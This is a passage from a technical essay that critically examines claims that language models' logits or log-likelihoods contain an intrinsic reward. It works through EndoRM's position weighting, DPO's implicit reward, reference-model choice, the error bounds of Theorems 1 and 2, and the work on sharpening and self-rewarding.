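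Minut and colleagues instead regard the difference, which they call spilled energy, as a fault, because they argue from the chain rule of probability that the two quantities should be identical. In their ideal case, every token before the last would have an endogenous reward of zero, as in the table's fourth row. The chain rule doesn't require the quantities to match, because it constrains only the ratio that the softmax computes at each step, and any offset leaves that ratio unchanged. But Minut and colleagues are right that training doesn't explicitly make the quantities match.

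Even so, Minut and colleagues report that the size of the gap separates correct from incorrect answers better than the raw logit does. They tested it on nine benchmarks with models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, and on arithmetic with Qwen3. The method needs no training and worked for both base and instruction-tuned models. In one example, LLaMA-3 8B processes "The capital of Italy is Rome" and "The capital of Italy is Sydney", and the gap helps to flag the second. Some of the signal may come from the token's log-probability, which is part of the gap, but the results suggest that the offsets of trained models aren't just noise.

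This may not help EndoRM, which adds up the rewards of all tokens, including punctuation. Minut and colleagues measure the gap only on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Rome" or "Sydney". The conference slides for *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (2026) list false positives on punctuation and on words that begin a sentence as a known limitation, so the method has to locate the answer first. The slides also report that taking the minimum over the answer's tokens works better than taking the mean.

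*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning for agents, using a 3-billion-parameter model and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The paper defines a token's energy as the negative log-sum-exp of a frozen model's logits, which is the soft value at α = 1 with its sign reversed. Average energy over the tokens that specify an action had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied within a group of attempts. Over reasoning tokens or full responses, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Even the positive result concerns only the spread of rewards, which shows a developer where there is something to learn but not which attempt is better.

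### The scorer with position weights

The cancellation argument so far assumes that all tokens have equal weight, but EndoRM gives the h-th token a weight of max(γ^(h−1), β). Li and colleagues set γ = 0.93 and β = 0.03 for RM-Bench, their main benchmark, and γ = 0.95 and β = 0 for reinforcement learning and one other benchmark.

With β = 0, the soft value of the context after token h enters the sum twice. It appears with a factor of −γ^(h−1) in the reward of token h and with a factor of +γ^h in the reward of the next token. The two no longer cancel, and together they leave −(1 − γ)γ^(h−1) V(sₕ₊₁). The score of a response is therefore

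α Σ γ^(h−1) log π(aₕ|sₕ) + V(prompt) − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(h−1) V(sₕ₊₁)

The first sum is a log-likelihood in which early tokens count more. The last sum is the leftover, and it depends on the offsets.

In the two-token example with γ = 0.95, AA now scores 0.307 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.257, and BA still scores −0.693. Suppose we add 40 to both logits after A. The first token's reward becomes −39.693 and the second's becomes 41, so AA scores −39.693 + 0.95 × 41 = −0.743. BA now scores higher, although the model is still more than seven times as likely to write AA. The offset can change the ranking only because the two tokens have different weights.

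The example needs a shift as large as 40 only because it has just one context to shift. In a long response, the leftover acts as a weighted average over all the contexts after the prompt, with weights that sum to almost 1. If one response's soft values are 2 points higher throughout than another's, its score falls by nearly 2 points relative to the other's, which is enough to cancel AA's lead.

The direction of the effect is also strange. If logits are Q-values, a high soft value means high expected future reward from that context, yet EndoRM scores a response lower for passing through such contexts. This happens because a high soft value lowers the reward of the token leading into the context and raises the next token's reward by the same amount, but the next token's reward has less weight.

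The leftover arises because the sum is discounted but the reward is not. Discounting the reward too would have avoided it. IQ-Learn and LC-ERD do this by defining the token reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′). With that definition and weights of γ^(h−1), the soft values cancel again and the score is the position-weighted log-likelihood plus V(prompt), whatever the offsets are.

The weights also make early tokens count more than later ones. At γ = 0.95 and β = 0, the first 20 tokens hold about 64% of the total weight of a long response, and the first 50 hold about 92%. The 300th token has a weight of roughly 0.0000002, so a final answer to a math problem that comes that late has practically no direct effect on the score. With the RM-Bench settings, the weights stop falling at the 50th token and stay at 0.03, so later tokens keep some influence. In a 500-token response, the first 49 tokens hold about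 half of the total weight. After the 50th token, the weights are constant, so the soft values cancel and only log-probabilities count.

In practice, these weights may help by limiting the effect of length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a plain log-likelihood can only fall as a response gets longer. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0, the weights sum to at most 20, however long the response is. The influence of earlier tokens on later ones is a weak reason for the weights, because a Q-function already includes a token's later consequences.

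EndoRM therefore differs from the log-likelihood by favoring early tokens and including a term that next-token training doesn't determine. To find out whether that term helps, one could score the same pairs with the plain log-likelihood, the position-weighted log-likelihood and EndoRM. Li and colleagues include neither log-likelihood score among their baselines.

### What a likelihood can still judge

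Proponents can accept all of this and still argue that a likelihood may be a good judgment if the prompt is well chosen, as the test with four system prompts suggests. A generative verifier's score is also a likelihood, and few people would object to calling that score a judgment.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that the word "likelihood" settles the matter. However, EndoRM scores the response itself, not a verdict on it, so the number of ways to phrase an answer affects the score. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to answering a question correctly, split equally among ten phrasings, and a 20% probability to one false answer that has only one natural phrasing. Each correct sentence then has a probability of 5%, and the false sentence is four times as likely. At α = 1 and with equal weights, the Bradley-Terry formula would give an 80% chance that people prefer the false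 sentence, even though the model is more likely to answer correctly than to give that false answer. A verifier that considers each sentence in turn doesn't have this problem, because it can answer "Yes" to all ten phrasings.

Another defense is that the extracted reward could help with credit assignment, working out which tokens made a response good or bad. Many training setups give a single reward at the end of the response. Clavier and colleagues explain why this is slow for methods that use the one-step Bellman equation. In a simple table of logits, the first update changes only the last token's value and each later update reaches one token further back, so it takes 500 updates to reach the first token of a 500-token response. A reward for every token avoids this delay. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a separate proof that supervised fine-tuning implicitly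 learns token-level rewards of this sort. The soft values could speed up learning if they were good estimates of how promising a context is, and the shaping theorem guarantees that they wouldn't change the optimal policy.

But α times the log-probability already gives every token a reward. It differs from the endogenous reward only by a shaping term, and the offsets don't affect it. Under this reward the soft value of every context is zero, so each token's reward includes everything that follows from it, and a learner doesn't have to look ahead. A developer who wants to credit individual tokens can therefore use the log-probabilities and ignore the offsets.

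## The case that the reward lies in the difference between two models

A response can be likely because it is good or because text of its kind is common, and a single model's likelihood doesn't separate the two. Some researchers therefore look for the reward in the difference between two models. The baseline-relative reward of a response is its log-probability under a tuned model minus its log-probability under a reference model, often the same model before tuning. Whatever makes the text common should raise both log-probabilities, so the subtraction should cancel its effect.

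Suppose response X has a log-probability of −20 under the tuned model and −18 under the reference, while response Y has −30 and −40. The tuned model is about 22,000 times as likely to write X as Y, so X ranks higher by likelihood alone. But subtracting the reference log-probability from the tuned one gives −2 for X and +10 for Y, so Y ranks higher by the difference. X might be a stock phrase that tuning made about seven times less likely, while Y might be a specific answer in unusual words that tuning made about 22,000 times more likely.

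Subtraction can also remove the effect of phrasing. In the earlier example, a model gave each of ten correct sentences a probability of 5% and a single false sentence 20%, so likelihood ranked the false one first. If a reference model gives each correct sentence 3% and the false one 30%, each correct sentence scores log(5/3) = 0.51 and the false one scores log(20/30) = −0.41. The number of phrasings no longer matters, as long as both models divide probability among them in the same way. The arbitrary offsets in the logits don't matter either, because the difference uses only log-probabilities.

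### The implicit reward of DPO

The best-known reward of this kind comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The paper begins by noting that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't state it as true in half of its answers.

Their derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. The best model for this goal multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales:

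π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

β log π(y|x) = r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x) − β log Z(x)

So the tuned model's log-likelihood is the reward plus the reference model's log-likelihood, apart from a constant for the prompt. Subtracting the reference term leaves the reward. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and would take far too much computation, but it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore put β times the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on preference pairs. With β = 0.1, the 12-point gap between Y and X becomes 1.2, and the formula predicts that people would choose Y about 77% of the time.

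Li, Xu and colleagues, who proposed the endogenous reward, derive it with an entropy bonus in place of the divergence penalty. Up to a constant per token, an entropy bonus is a penalty for departing from a reference model that gives every token the same probability. The endogenous reward is therefore also a difference between two models, but its reference contains no information about language. Subtracting this reference doesn't change the ranking of responses of equal length, so common text still scores higher for being common.

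DPO doesn't show that a reward exists without preference data. Any two models define a difference, but the one in DPO reflects people's preferences only because training fits it to their choices. At the start of training, the tuned model and the reference are usually identical, so the implicit reward of every response is zero.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues extended the idea to single tokens in *From r to Q*. They showed that β log(π/π_ref) for a token differs from its reward only by a potential-based shaping term. To illustrate this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary about a job offer, they then changed a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The token rewards changed mainly at these two errors, although the model had learned only from judgments of whole summaries. The researchers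 describe this evidence as qualitative. How well such rewards generalize is a separate question, and the title of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) suggests they may generalize poorly.

### Rewards from demonstrations alone

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use no preference pairs. Their group, at Monash University, is separate from the one behind EndoRM, but their central proof uses the same telescoping argument. The proof shows that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn, with no discounting and no penalty on the reward. The result therefore has the same ambiguity about offsets. They avoid it by dropping the soft values and using the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities minus those of a reference model as the reward.

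The reward subtracts a reference model's log-likelihood because a plain log-likelihood favors short responses, and a model trained to maximize it tends to stop too early. The reference is a checkpoint of the same model saved halfway through fine-tuning, so the reward measures what the second half of fine-tuning changed.

Their algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, first fine-tunes a base model on demonstrations and freezes both the final model and the halfway checkpoint. A copy of the final model then writes responses to the training prompts. Each token's reward is the difference between its log-probabilities under the two frozen models, and its return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. The algorithm raises the log-probabilities of tokens with positive returns, lowers those of tokens with negative returns, and repeats the process with new responses. (REINFORCE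 is the name of this standard update rule.)

Li, Vu and colleagues took 100,000 prompts with demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset and used the same prompts in both stages. GPT-4o compared each resulting model with the fine-tuned model it started from, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. Each cell gives the win rates on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA, three sets of instructions.

| Base model | Halfway reference subtracted | Log-probability only | Soft values included |
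|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 / 62.5 / 62.7 | 49.8 / 46.4 / 46.0 | 58.8 / 59.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 / 55.2 / 59.8 | 46.6 / 44.9 / 45.7 | 55.0 / 52.9 / 58.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 / 60.7 / 59.3 | 44.5 / 40.3 / 42.7 | 53.9 / 51.8 / 52.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 / 58.9 / 66.8 | 50.6 / 48.1 / 48.8 | 63.5 / 56.0 / 62.2 |

The models won all 12 comparisons when trained with the reference, but lost 11 of them when trained on log-probability alone. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, rose by 0.22 to 0.46 with the reference and fell slightly without it. This is good evidence that subtracting a reference can make a likelihood much more useful for training.

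According to the paper's formula, the variant in the last column adds the soft values back to the log-probability and subtracts no reference, which gives the endogenous reward of the fine-tuned model. It also won all 12 comparisons. Yet Li, Vu and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the soft values don't affect the expected update. The last two columns should therefore be about equal, but they differ by 8 to 14 points. Perhaps the variant kept the halfway reference and the formula omits it, or perhaps the soft values made the updates less noisy. If the second explanation is right, subtracting a reference isn't the only way to make the reward usable, and the experiment gives the endogenous reward some support.

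In all 12 comparisons, giving the reward token by token worked better than giving the same total at the end of the response. For Mistral, the end-of-response reward left the model slightly worse than its starting point. The researchers also tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1, and 1, which means no discounting, worked best. EndoRM does discount, but it uses a different reward.

The paper's theoretical guarantees are weaker than these results. One theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy divided by a constant μ, which measures the curvature of a penalty on the reward. But the proof that fine-tuning is IQ-Learn assumes no such penalty, so μ is zero and the theorem places no limit on the error. The theorem also assumes that the learned policy matches the expert exactly, and adding a strongly curved penalty would then force the ideal reward to be the one with the smallest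 penalty, whatever the expert did.

### The base model as the reference

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, subtract the base model's log-probability instead. They give the difference for the whole response as a single reward at its end and train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. They fine-tuned on 326,000 instruction examples and took the PPO prompts from a preference dataset, ignoring its labels.

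For Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after fine-tuning to 32.4 after PPO. Fine-tuning for six epochs instead of two lowered the average to 24.2, so extra imitation doesn't explain the gain. For LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, rose from 28.4% to 41.5%. PPO with a public reward model trained on preferences reached only 31.1%. That comparison involves only one public reward model, and not every score improved. LLaMA3's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 18.3% on one version of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

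The difference also creates a length bias, opposite to the log-likelihood's. On text that the fine-tuned model writes itself, the average difference per token is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the fine-tuned model to the base model, which is never negative, so longer responses tend to get more reward. When Zhang and colleagues gave the reward token by token, the responses kept getting longer and worse. They report that giving the whole reward at the end of the response solved this. The total for a given response is the same either way, so the change must have worked by altering how PPO assigns credit to tokens, not by removing the incentive to write more.

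Some of the incentive to write longer answers may have remained. In a second experiment, the researchers added 9,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 before the PPO stage. PPO then raised LLaMA3's win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.3% to 23.5%, but the length-corrected win rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%. The pattern was the same for Mistral. Without the extra demonstrations, PPO raised the length-corrected rate from 9.0% to 12.5% for Mistral and from 9.5% to 11.9% for LLaMA3.

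DPO's formula for the best model shows what this kind of training aims at. Suppose PPO penalizes divergence from the fine-tuned model with a coefficient of 0.5, one of the two values Zhang and colleagues used. A response's score is then its log-probability under the fine-tuned model plus twice the difference, and the best model favors responses with higher scores. In the example at the start, X scores −20 − 4 = −24 and Y scores −30 + 20 = −10, so the best model would write Y far more often than X, although the fine-tuned model does the reverse. Training thus amplifies whatever fine-tuning changed.

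### What the difference measures

Statisticians use the same log-ratio to decide which of two distributions a sample came from. A high baseline-relative reward is evidence that the text came from the tuned model rather than the reference. It indicates quality only if the two models differ mainly in the quality of the text they produce.

Suppose many demonstrations open with "Certainly!", so the tuned model starts its answers this way 60% of the time and the base model 0.1% of the time. The opening then gets a reward of log(600), or about 6.4. Suppose tuning also raises the probability of the right number in a calculation from 80% to 90%, and lowers that of the only wrong alternative from 20% to 10%. The right number gets a reward of 0.12 and the wrong one −0.69, a difference of 0.81, which is about an eighth of the reward for opening with "Certainly!".

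The example also shows that subtraction can remove information about quality along with the effect of how common a response is. The base model was already good at the calculation, so most of its preference for the right number cancels. A baseline-relative reward is small for anything the reference model already does well, which is a drawback for a general judge of responses.

Even the sign of the reward depends on the reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that the implicit reward can't be positive on average for text the reference model generates. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and then use it as the reference for DPO. In that case, the implicit reward of preferred responses should fall on average during training, even as the gap between their reward and that of rejected responses grows. A response with a negative reward is therefore not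 necessarily bad.

Some evidence suggests that the difference follows human or AI preferences without training on them. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured, during supervised fine-tuning, how well the model's implicit reward agreed with existing preference labels for AlpacaEval responses. Closer agreement correlated with better benchmark performance. This fits the view that good demonstrations teach a model something about quality, but a correlation across checkpoints doesn't separate quality from the style annotators like.

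### Who chooses the reference

The two groups that learn from demonstrations chose different references, and the mathematics doesn't say which is right. Wang and colleagues unintentionally show why. They derive supervised fine-tuning from an objective that penalizes departures from the base model, and conclude that it learns the same kind of implicit reward as DPO. But in their final formula the terms with the reference model don't change during training, so they have no effect on the updates. (The derivation also treats a function as linear everywhere when it is linear only between −1/2 and 1/2, a range that the log-ratio of a long response can easily leave.)

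A developer could therefore run the same fine-tuning and afterward choose the base model, a halfway checkpoint or a uniform distribution as the reference. Each choice gives a different reward. The next-token objective determines neither the reference nor the offsets.

Because the penalty is missing, Wang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate to keep the model closer to its base. After DPO, the smaller rate raised Mistral's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.6% to 21.5%, and LLaMA3's from 17.3% to 19.4%. Two other training objectives that keep the reference in the updates added another 0.2 to 2.1 points. These gains suggest that staying near the base model helps later preference training, but they don't identify a correct reference.

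The same researchers also tested whether the soft values are meaningful. They fine-tuned four copies of LLaMA3 on separate parts of a dataset and had each rank steps in math solutions by soft value. The four rankings were almost identical, and rankings from models with different training data or a different base model also correlated positively. This shows that the soft values aren't random, but not that the higher-ranked steps are better, since the four copies shared a base model and could have inherited the same errors.

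In practice, people choose a reference model by checking which one gives good results. Li, Vu and colleagues found that the halfway checkpoint worked best. An earlier one inflated the rewards and made them noisier, while a later one was so close to the final model that little signal remained. For open-ended writing, *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) instead compares a specialist model fine-tuned on high-quality examples with a generalist.

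Each choice brings in supervision. DPO needs someone to say which of two responses is better, and the other methods need someone to decide which demonstrations are worth imitating. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that poor demonstrations or overfitting can make their reward less reliable on new prompts. Language models also wrote many of the demonstrations, including those in Open-Orca and the 9,000 from GPT-4. If those models had been through preference training, as GPT-4 had, human preferences shaped the reward even though the method used no preference labels.

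### What is left for pretraining

Self-Rewarding PPO is awkward for the claim that pretraining alone suffices because it subtracts the base model's log-likelihood, treating it as a measure of how common a response is rather than how good. With equal token weights, the endogenous reward uses that same log-likelihood to rank responses by quality.

The conflict is milder if a developer applies the endogenous reward to an instruction-tuned model. By DPO's equation, the tuned model's likelihood combines the base model's likelihood with the preferences that tuning added. It can still rank responses well when the two agree, or when the responses are about equally likely under the base model. But a good ranking from a tuned model doesn't show that pretraining alone supplied the reward.

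One could try to build a reward without demonstrations or preference labels by subtracting one base model from another, such as an early pretraining checkpoint from a later one. This reward would favor whatever the later training made more likely, which could include better reasoning but also boilerplate and popular misconceptions. The experiments above don't test this idea, because each of their rewards uses at least one model tuned on demonstrations or preferences.

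It is easier to defend the weaker claim that pretraining may let a limited set of good examples define a reward for many other prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward learned from demonstrations remained useful on prompts outside the fine-tuning data, and that its usefulness there depends on how well the base model itself generalizes. They expect small models such as Phi-2 to struggle. Learning a reward this way would save much of the cost of collecting comparisons, though someone would still have to choose the examples.

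## What the error bounds prove

Li and colleagues offer two theorems to show that the endogenous reward is useful. The first bounds how far preferences computed from the endogenous reward can differ from the true ones. The second bounds the losses of a model trained on its own reward, and this bound is smaller than the one for a model that only imitates. They believe this is the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning works for language models. The proofs are correct apart from one easily fixed error, but much of the conclusion is already assumed in the premises.

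### An expert who is optimal by assumption

Both theorems rest on the premise of an expert, π_E, who is optimal for an unknown true reward r* plus an entropy bonus of strength α. The total true reward of a complete response then has the same form as the endogenous reward, with the expert's probabilities in place of the model's:

r*(response) = α log π_E(response|prompt) + V(prompt)

where V(prompt) is the same for every response. If the expert writes response A twice as often as response B, A is better by α log 2. "Better" and "more likely to come from the expert" mean the same thing here.

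Any policy that gives every token some probability is optimal for some reward, so even a policy that writes spam can meet this assumption. The theorems are useful only if r* is also the reward users care about, and mathematics can't establish that. For a base model, it amounts to assuming that frequent text is good.

### How accurate the model has to be

Let ε be the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any context. For two H-token responses to the same prompt, Theorem 1 guarantees that the Bradley-Terry preference computed from the endogenous reward differs from the one computed from r* by at most αHε/2.

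The model's log-likelihood for each response is off by at most Hε, so the difference between the two rewards is off by at most 2αHε. The Bradley-Terry formula, whose slope is never more than 1/4, turns this difference into a probability, so the probability is off by at most αHε/2.

For a 500-token response and α = 1, the theorem bounds the error in the predicted preference probability by 250ε. A constant guess of 50% is never off by more than 0.5, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points requires an ε of at most 0.0004. If the expert gives a token a 50% chance, the model's probability must then be between 49.98% and 50.02%. The same guarantee allows an ε of up to 0.01 for a 20-token answer and 0.2 for a one-token verdict. At the same ε, the theorem therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for a generative verifier than for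 a scorer of long responses, provided the "expert" for the verifier is someone who gives good verdicts.

A smaller α also shrinks the bound, but it doesn't help with ranking, because it shrinks every difference in reward and pushes all the predicted preferences toward 50%. Whatever α is, the two rewards are guaranteed to agree on which of two responses is better only if the expert's log-likelihoods for those responses differ by more than 2Hε. With H = 500 tokens and ε = 0.01, the expert has to be about 22,000 times as likely to write one response as the other.

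These are worst-case bounds, and errors on different tokens partly cancel, so a real model may rank responses far better than the theorem guarantees. But ε is hard to keep small, because next-token training reduces the average error over contexts in the data, while ε is the maximum error over all contexts. If the expert gives some token a one-in-a-billion chance and the model gives it one in a million, ε is at least 6.9, however rarely anyone writes that token. If the expert gives the token zero probability and the model doesn't, ε is infinite.

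The theorem also applies only when all tokens have equal weight. EndoRM weights tokens by position, which leaves soft values in the score, and ε does not bound those values.

### Where the quadratic term goes

Theorem 2 compares an imitator, trained only by next-token prediction, with a self-trained model, which is assumed to maximize the imitator's endogenous reward perfectly. For a response of H tokens, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, the expert's expected total reward exceeds the imitator's by at most (√2/2)H(H + 1)ε and the self-trained model's by at most 2αHε. Doubling the response length roughly quadruples the imitator's bound but only doubles the self-trained model's.

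The quadratic term comes from compounding errors. A wrong token changes the context for everything after it, so the proof charges the error at each token against the reward of that token and all later ones. This makes H(H + 1)/2 charges. (The slip is here. Li and colleagues omit the square root in Pinsker's inequality, which converts a Kullback-Leibler divergence into a difference between probabilities. Since ε limits every log-ratio directly, one can bound that difference by e^ε − 1, which is about ε, and reach a result of the same order.)

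For the self-trained model, the proof compares two rewards instead of two policies. It builds an intermediate reward from the imitator's log-probabilities and the expert's soft values. This reward differs from the endogenous reward only by a potential, so by the shaping theorem the self-trained model is optimal for both and scores at least as high as the expert under the intermediate reward. Any loss under r* must therefore come from the gap between r* and the intermediate reward. The soft values cancel in that gap, leaving α times the summed errors in log-probability, which is at most αHε for any response. The gap enters once for the expert's responses and once for the self-trained model's, so the total loss is at most 2αHε.

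The proof removes the quadratic term by using only finished responses, where each token contributes at most αε. It does not depend on how one error leads to another.

It can do this because ε bounds the imitator's error in every context. The self-trained model may write text unlike anything in the training data, and the proof assumes that the imitator's probabilities are just as accurate there. Compounding errors are a problem mainly because learners do badly in contexts they haven't seen, so this assumption removes most of the problem that reinforcement learning is supposed to solve.

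### A better bound for the imitator

The same reasoning about finished responses works for the imitator. If every token's log-probability is within ε of the expert's, the imitator writes each complete response at least e^(−Hε) times as often as the expert does. If the total reward of a response lies between 0 and R, the imitator loses at most

(1 − e^(−Hε)) R ≤ HεR

For a math problem that earns 1 point if solved and 0 otherwise, R is 1 and the bound is linear in H. It becomes quadratic only if the total reward grows with the length.

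Even this is too pessimistic. The expert's and imitator's token probabilities each add up to one, so overestimates and underestimates offset each other, and the KL divergence between expert and imitator is at most ε²/2 per token. Over a whole response, the divergence is at most Hε²/2, so by Pinsker's inequality the imitator loses at most Rε√H/2. If ε = 0.001 and each token in a 1,000-token response can earn up to 1 point, Theorem 2 limits the loss to 708 of the 1,000 points, while this bound limits it to 16.

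The self-trained model's bound is still lower in this example, at 2α points. With token rewards between 0 and 1, α also has to be small. If the expert makes one final token a million times as likely as another, α can be at most about 0.07.

But a smaller upper bound on loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. Suppose a response is a single token, A or B. The expert writes A 51% of the time, and the imitator writes it 49% of the time. Under the premise, A is better by 0.04α, so the imitator loses only 0.0008α compared with the expert. The self-trained model always writes B, because the imitator gives B a higher probability. It loses 0.0204α, about 25 times as much as the imitator. Both losses are within the bounds of Theorem 2.

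### What imitation theory had already found

About a year earlier, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, had questioned the quadratic term on other grounds. They studied behavior cloning with the log loss, the objective of next-token prediction, and allowed the expert to be any policy, optimal or not. They proved that if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the imitator loses at most a constant times R log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. Length has no separate effect as long as the policy uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do.

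Older analyses added up errors token by token. Foster and colleagues instead considered the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a sequence. Until they first disagree, both have the same context, so the proof doesn't need to account for drift between their contexts.

Writers don't always pick the same next word, though, and the results are less favorable for experts whose choices involve some randomness. If the total reward can grow in proportion to H, the imitator may need on the order of H² demonstrations. No imitation algorithm can avoid this in general, even one that can consult the expert during training. Training on an endogenous reward uses the same demonstrations, so it faces the same limit unless the optimal-expert premise lets it avoid that limit. Foster and colleagues mention other work in which inverse reinforcement learning depends less on length when the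 learner knows how actions change the state, as it does in text.

Compounding errors can also return when a model can't represent the expert. Foster and colleagues found that losses increased with length in a small language task, closing nested brackets in the right order, but not for a simulated walker or an Atari game. They attribute the increase to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. So language models may well have compounding errors, but Theorem 2 doesn't show that a model's own reward corrects them.

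### Always the most likely response

The self-trained model maximizes the endogenous reward with no entropy bonus. Since the total reward of a response is α times its log-likelihood plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, the best policy always outputs the imitator's most likely response.

The endogenous reward is constructed so that the imitator is already optimal when the bonus is kept at strength α. Training with that bonus would therefore change nothing, and all the improvement comes from dropping it. The expert is optimal with the bonus, but Theorem 2 leaves the bonus out of the expert's score, so any response other than the expert's most likely one counts as lost reward.

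If the imitator is perfect (ε = 0), it has no errors to compound, and both bounds are zero. Training would still turn it into a model that always writes the expert's most common response, and according to the premise, this new model is better than the expert.

Comparing the two models directly makes a stronger case for self-training than Li and colleagues do. Under the premise, the true reward of the imitator's top response is at least α times (its log-likelihood − Hε), leaving out the constant for the prompt. The average true reward of the imitator's samples is at most α times their average log-likelihood under the imitator, because their average log-likelihood under the expert can't be higher. Self-training therefore helps whenever the top response's log-likelihood exceeds the average by more than Hε. Suppose sampled responses have an average log-likelihood of −1 per token and the top response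 has −0.2. Self-training is then sure to help if ε is below 0.8, a far milder requirement than the ones above.

This argument, too, depends on the expert's most frequent response being its best. Suppose experts solve a hard problem 40% of the time and their errors are scattered over many different answers. Always giving the most common answer then raises accuracy from 40% to 100%. But if they solve it 30% of the time and make the same mistake 35% of the time, always giving the most common answer lowers accuracy from 30% to zero. The example ignores differences in wording, which can also keep a correct answer from being the most likely response. A request such as "suggest a name for my cat" may have no best answer, and most people would want some variety.

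### Why a second round adds nothing

Li and colleagues conclude that extracting a new reward from the self-trained model and training on it again would not improve the model further. The self-trained model is already optimal for that reward, so another round returns the same model. That model gives its highest-ranked response a probability of 1, and the first round has already captured all the improvement that the imitator's ranking of responses can provide.

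Real training usually stops short of this point because developers penalize departures from the starting model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give the best policy for a reward equal to the log-likelihood and a penalty with coefficient β. Its probabilities are proportional to

π_base(response|prompt)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. A second round that uses the new model as both the reward and the starting point gives 86.6%, 11.2% and 2.2%. The order of the responses stays the same in every round. So with a penalty, a second round does have an effect, but it only moves the model closer to where a single unpenalized round would have taken it.

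A weak penalty amplifies differences in likelihood between responses much more. Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 in their reinforcement learning experiment. With equal token weights and α = 1, the exponent would be 101, and a response that was 10% more likely than another would become about 15,000 times as likely. Their actual reward had unequal weights, and training rarely reaches the optimum, so this calculation shows only the direction in which training pushes the model.

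### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening and study it without assuming an optimal expert. They argue that a model can improve without outside feedback, even though it can't create new information, because some of the information it already contains is hard to extract. A model can quickly compute the likelihood of any given response, but finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. Training can do this search in advance and store the result in the model's parameters.

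Huang and colleagues analyze two methods. One samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes on it. The other uses reinforcement learning with the log-likelihood as the reward. For both, success means that the trained model gives nearly all its probability to the base model's most likely response on nearly all prompts. They acknowledge that the usefulness of this response is a "tacit assumption". In their experiments, choosing the most likely of several samples often improved accuracy, but it could also favor short answers that left out the reasoning.

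The guarantees have conditions of their own:

- **Coverage.** The base model must produce its top response often enough for sampling to find it. The measure is the average over prompts of 1/π_base(top response), and the number of samples has to grow in proportion to it. This can be very demanding for long text. If each token of a 500-token top response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 10^(−23).
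- **Realizability.** The class of models available to training must include the sharpened model that the method aims for.
- **Margin.** The reinforcement learning method also needs the top response to be clearly more likely than the runner-up. In the bound, a margin one-tenth the size requires 100 times as many samples.

Huang and colleagues call their coverage condition somewhat stringent and relax it by also accepting responses whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. They also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can work without coverage for some classes of models.

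These results appeared about six months before those of Li and colleagues and include a guarantee for reinforcement learning on a model's own likelihood, which weakens Li and colleagues' claim to a first proof. The earlier guarantee is more limited, since it counts reaching the most likely response as success whether or not that response is good. But the results show what it takes to reach that response from a limited number of samples, a problem that Theorem 2 avoids by assuming perfect optimization.

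### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

In a more recent analysis, *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that repeated training lets a model overcome a poor start. They study a model trained for T rounds, each with the model's current log-likelihood as the reward and a penalty for departing from its current version. Their result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a second round is useless, because Li and colleagues assume a full, unpenalized optimization in the first round, whereas here each round is a limited step that learns from n sampled pairs of responses.

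The main theorem is about the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, this share is at most a constant times

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the coverage measure from the sharpening analysis, applied to the starting model, so a large value means the model is rarely confident. The margin γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The constant c is the lowest probability the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues think this is why self-rewarding works.

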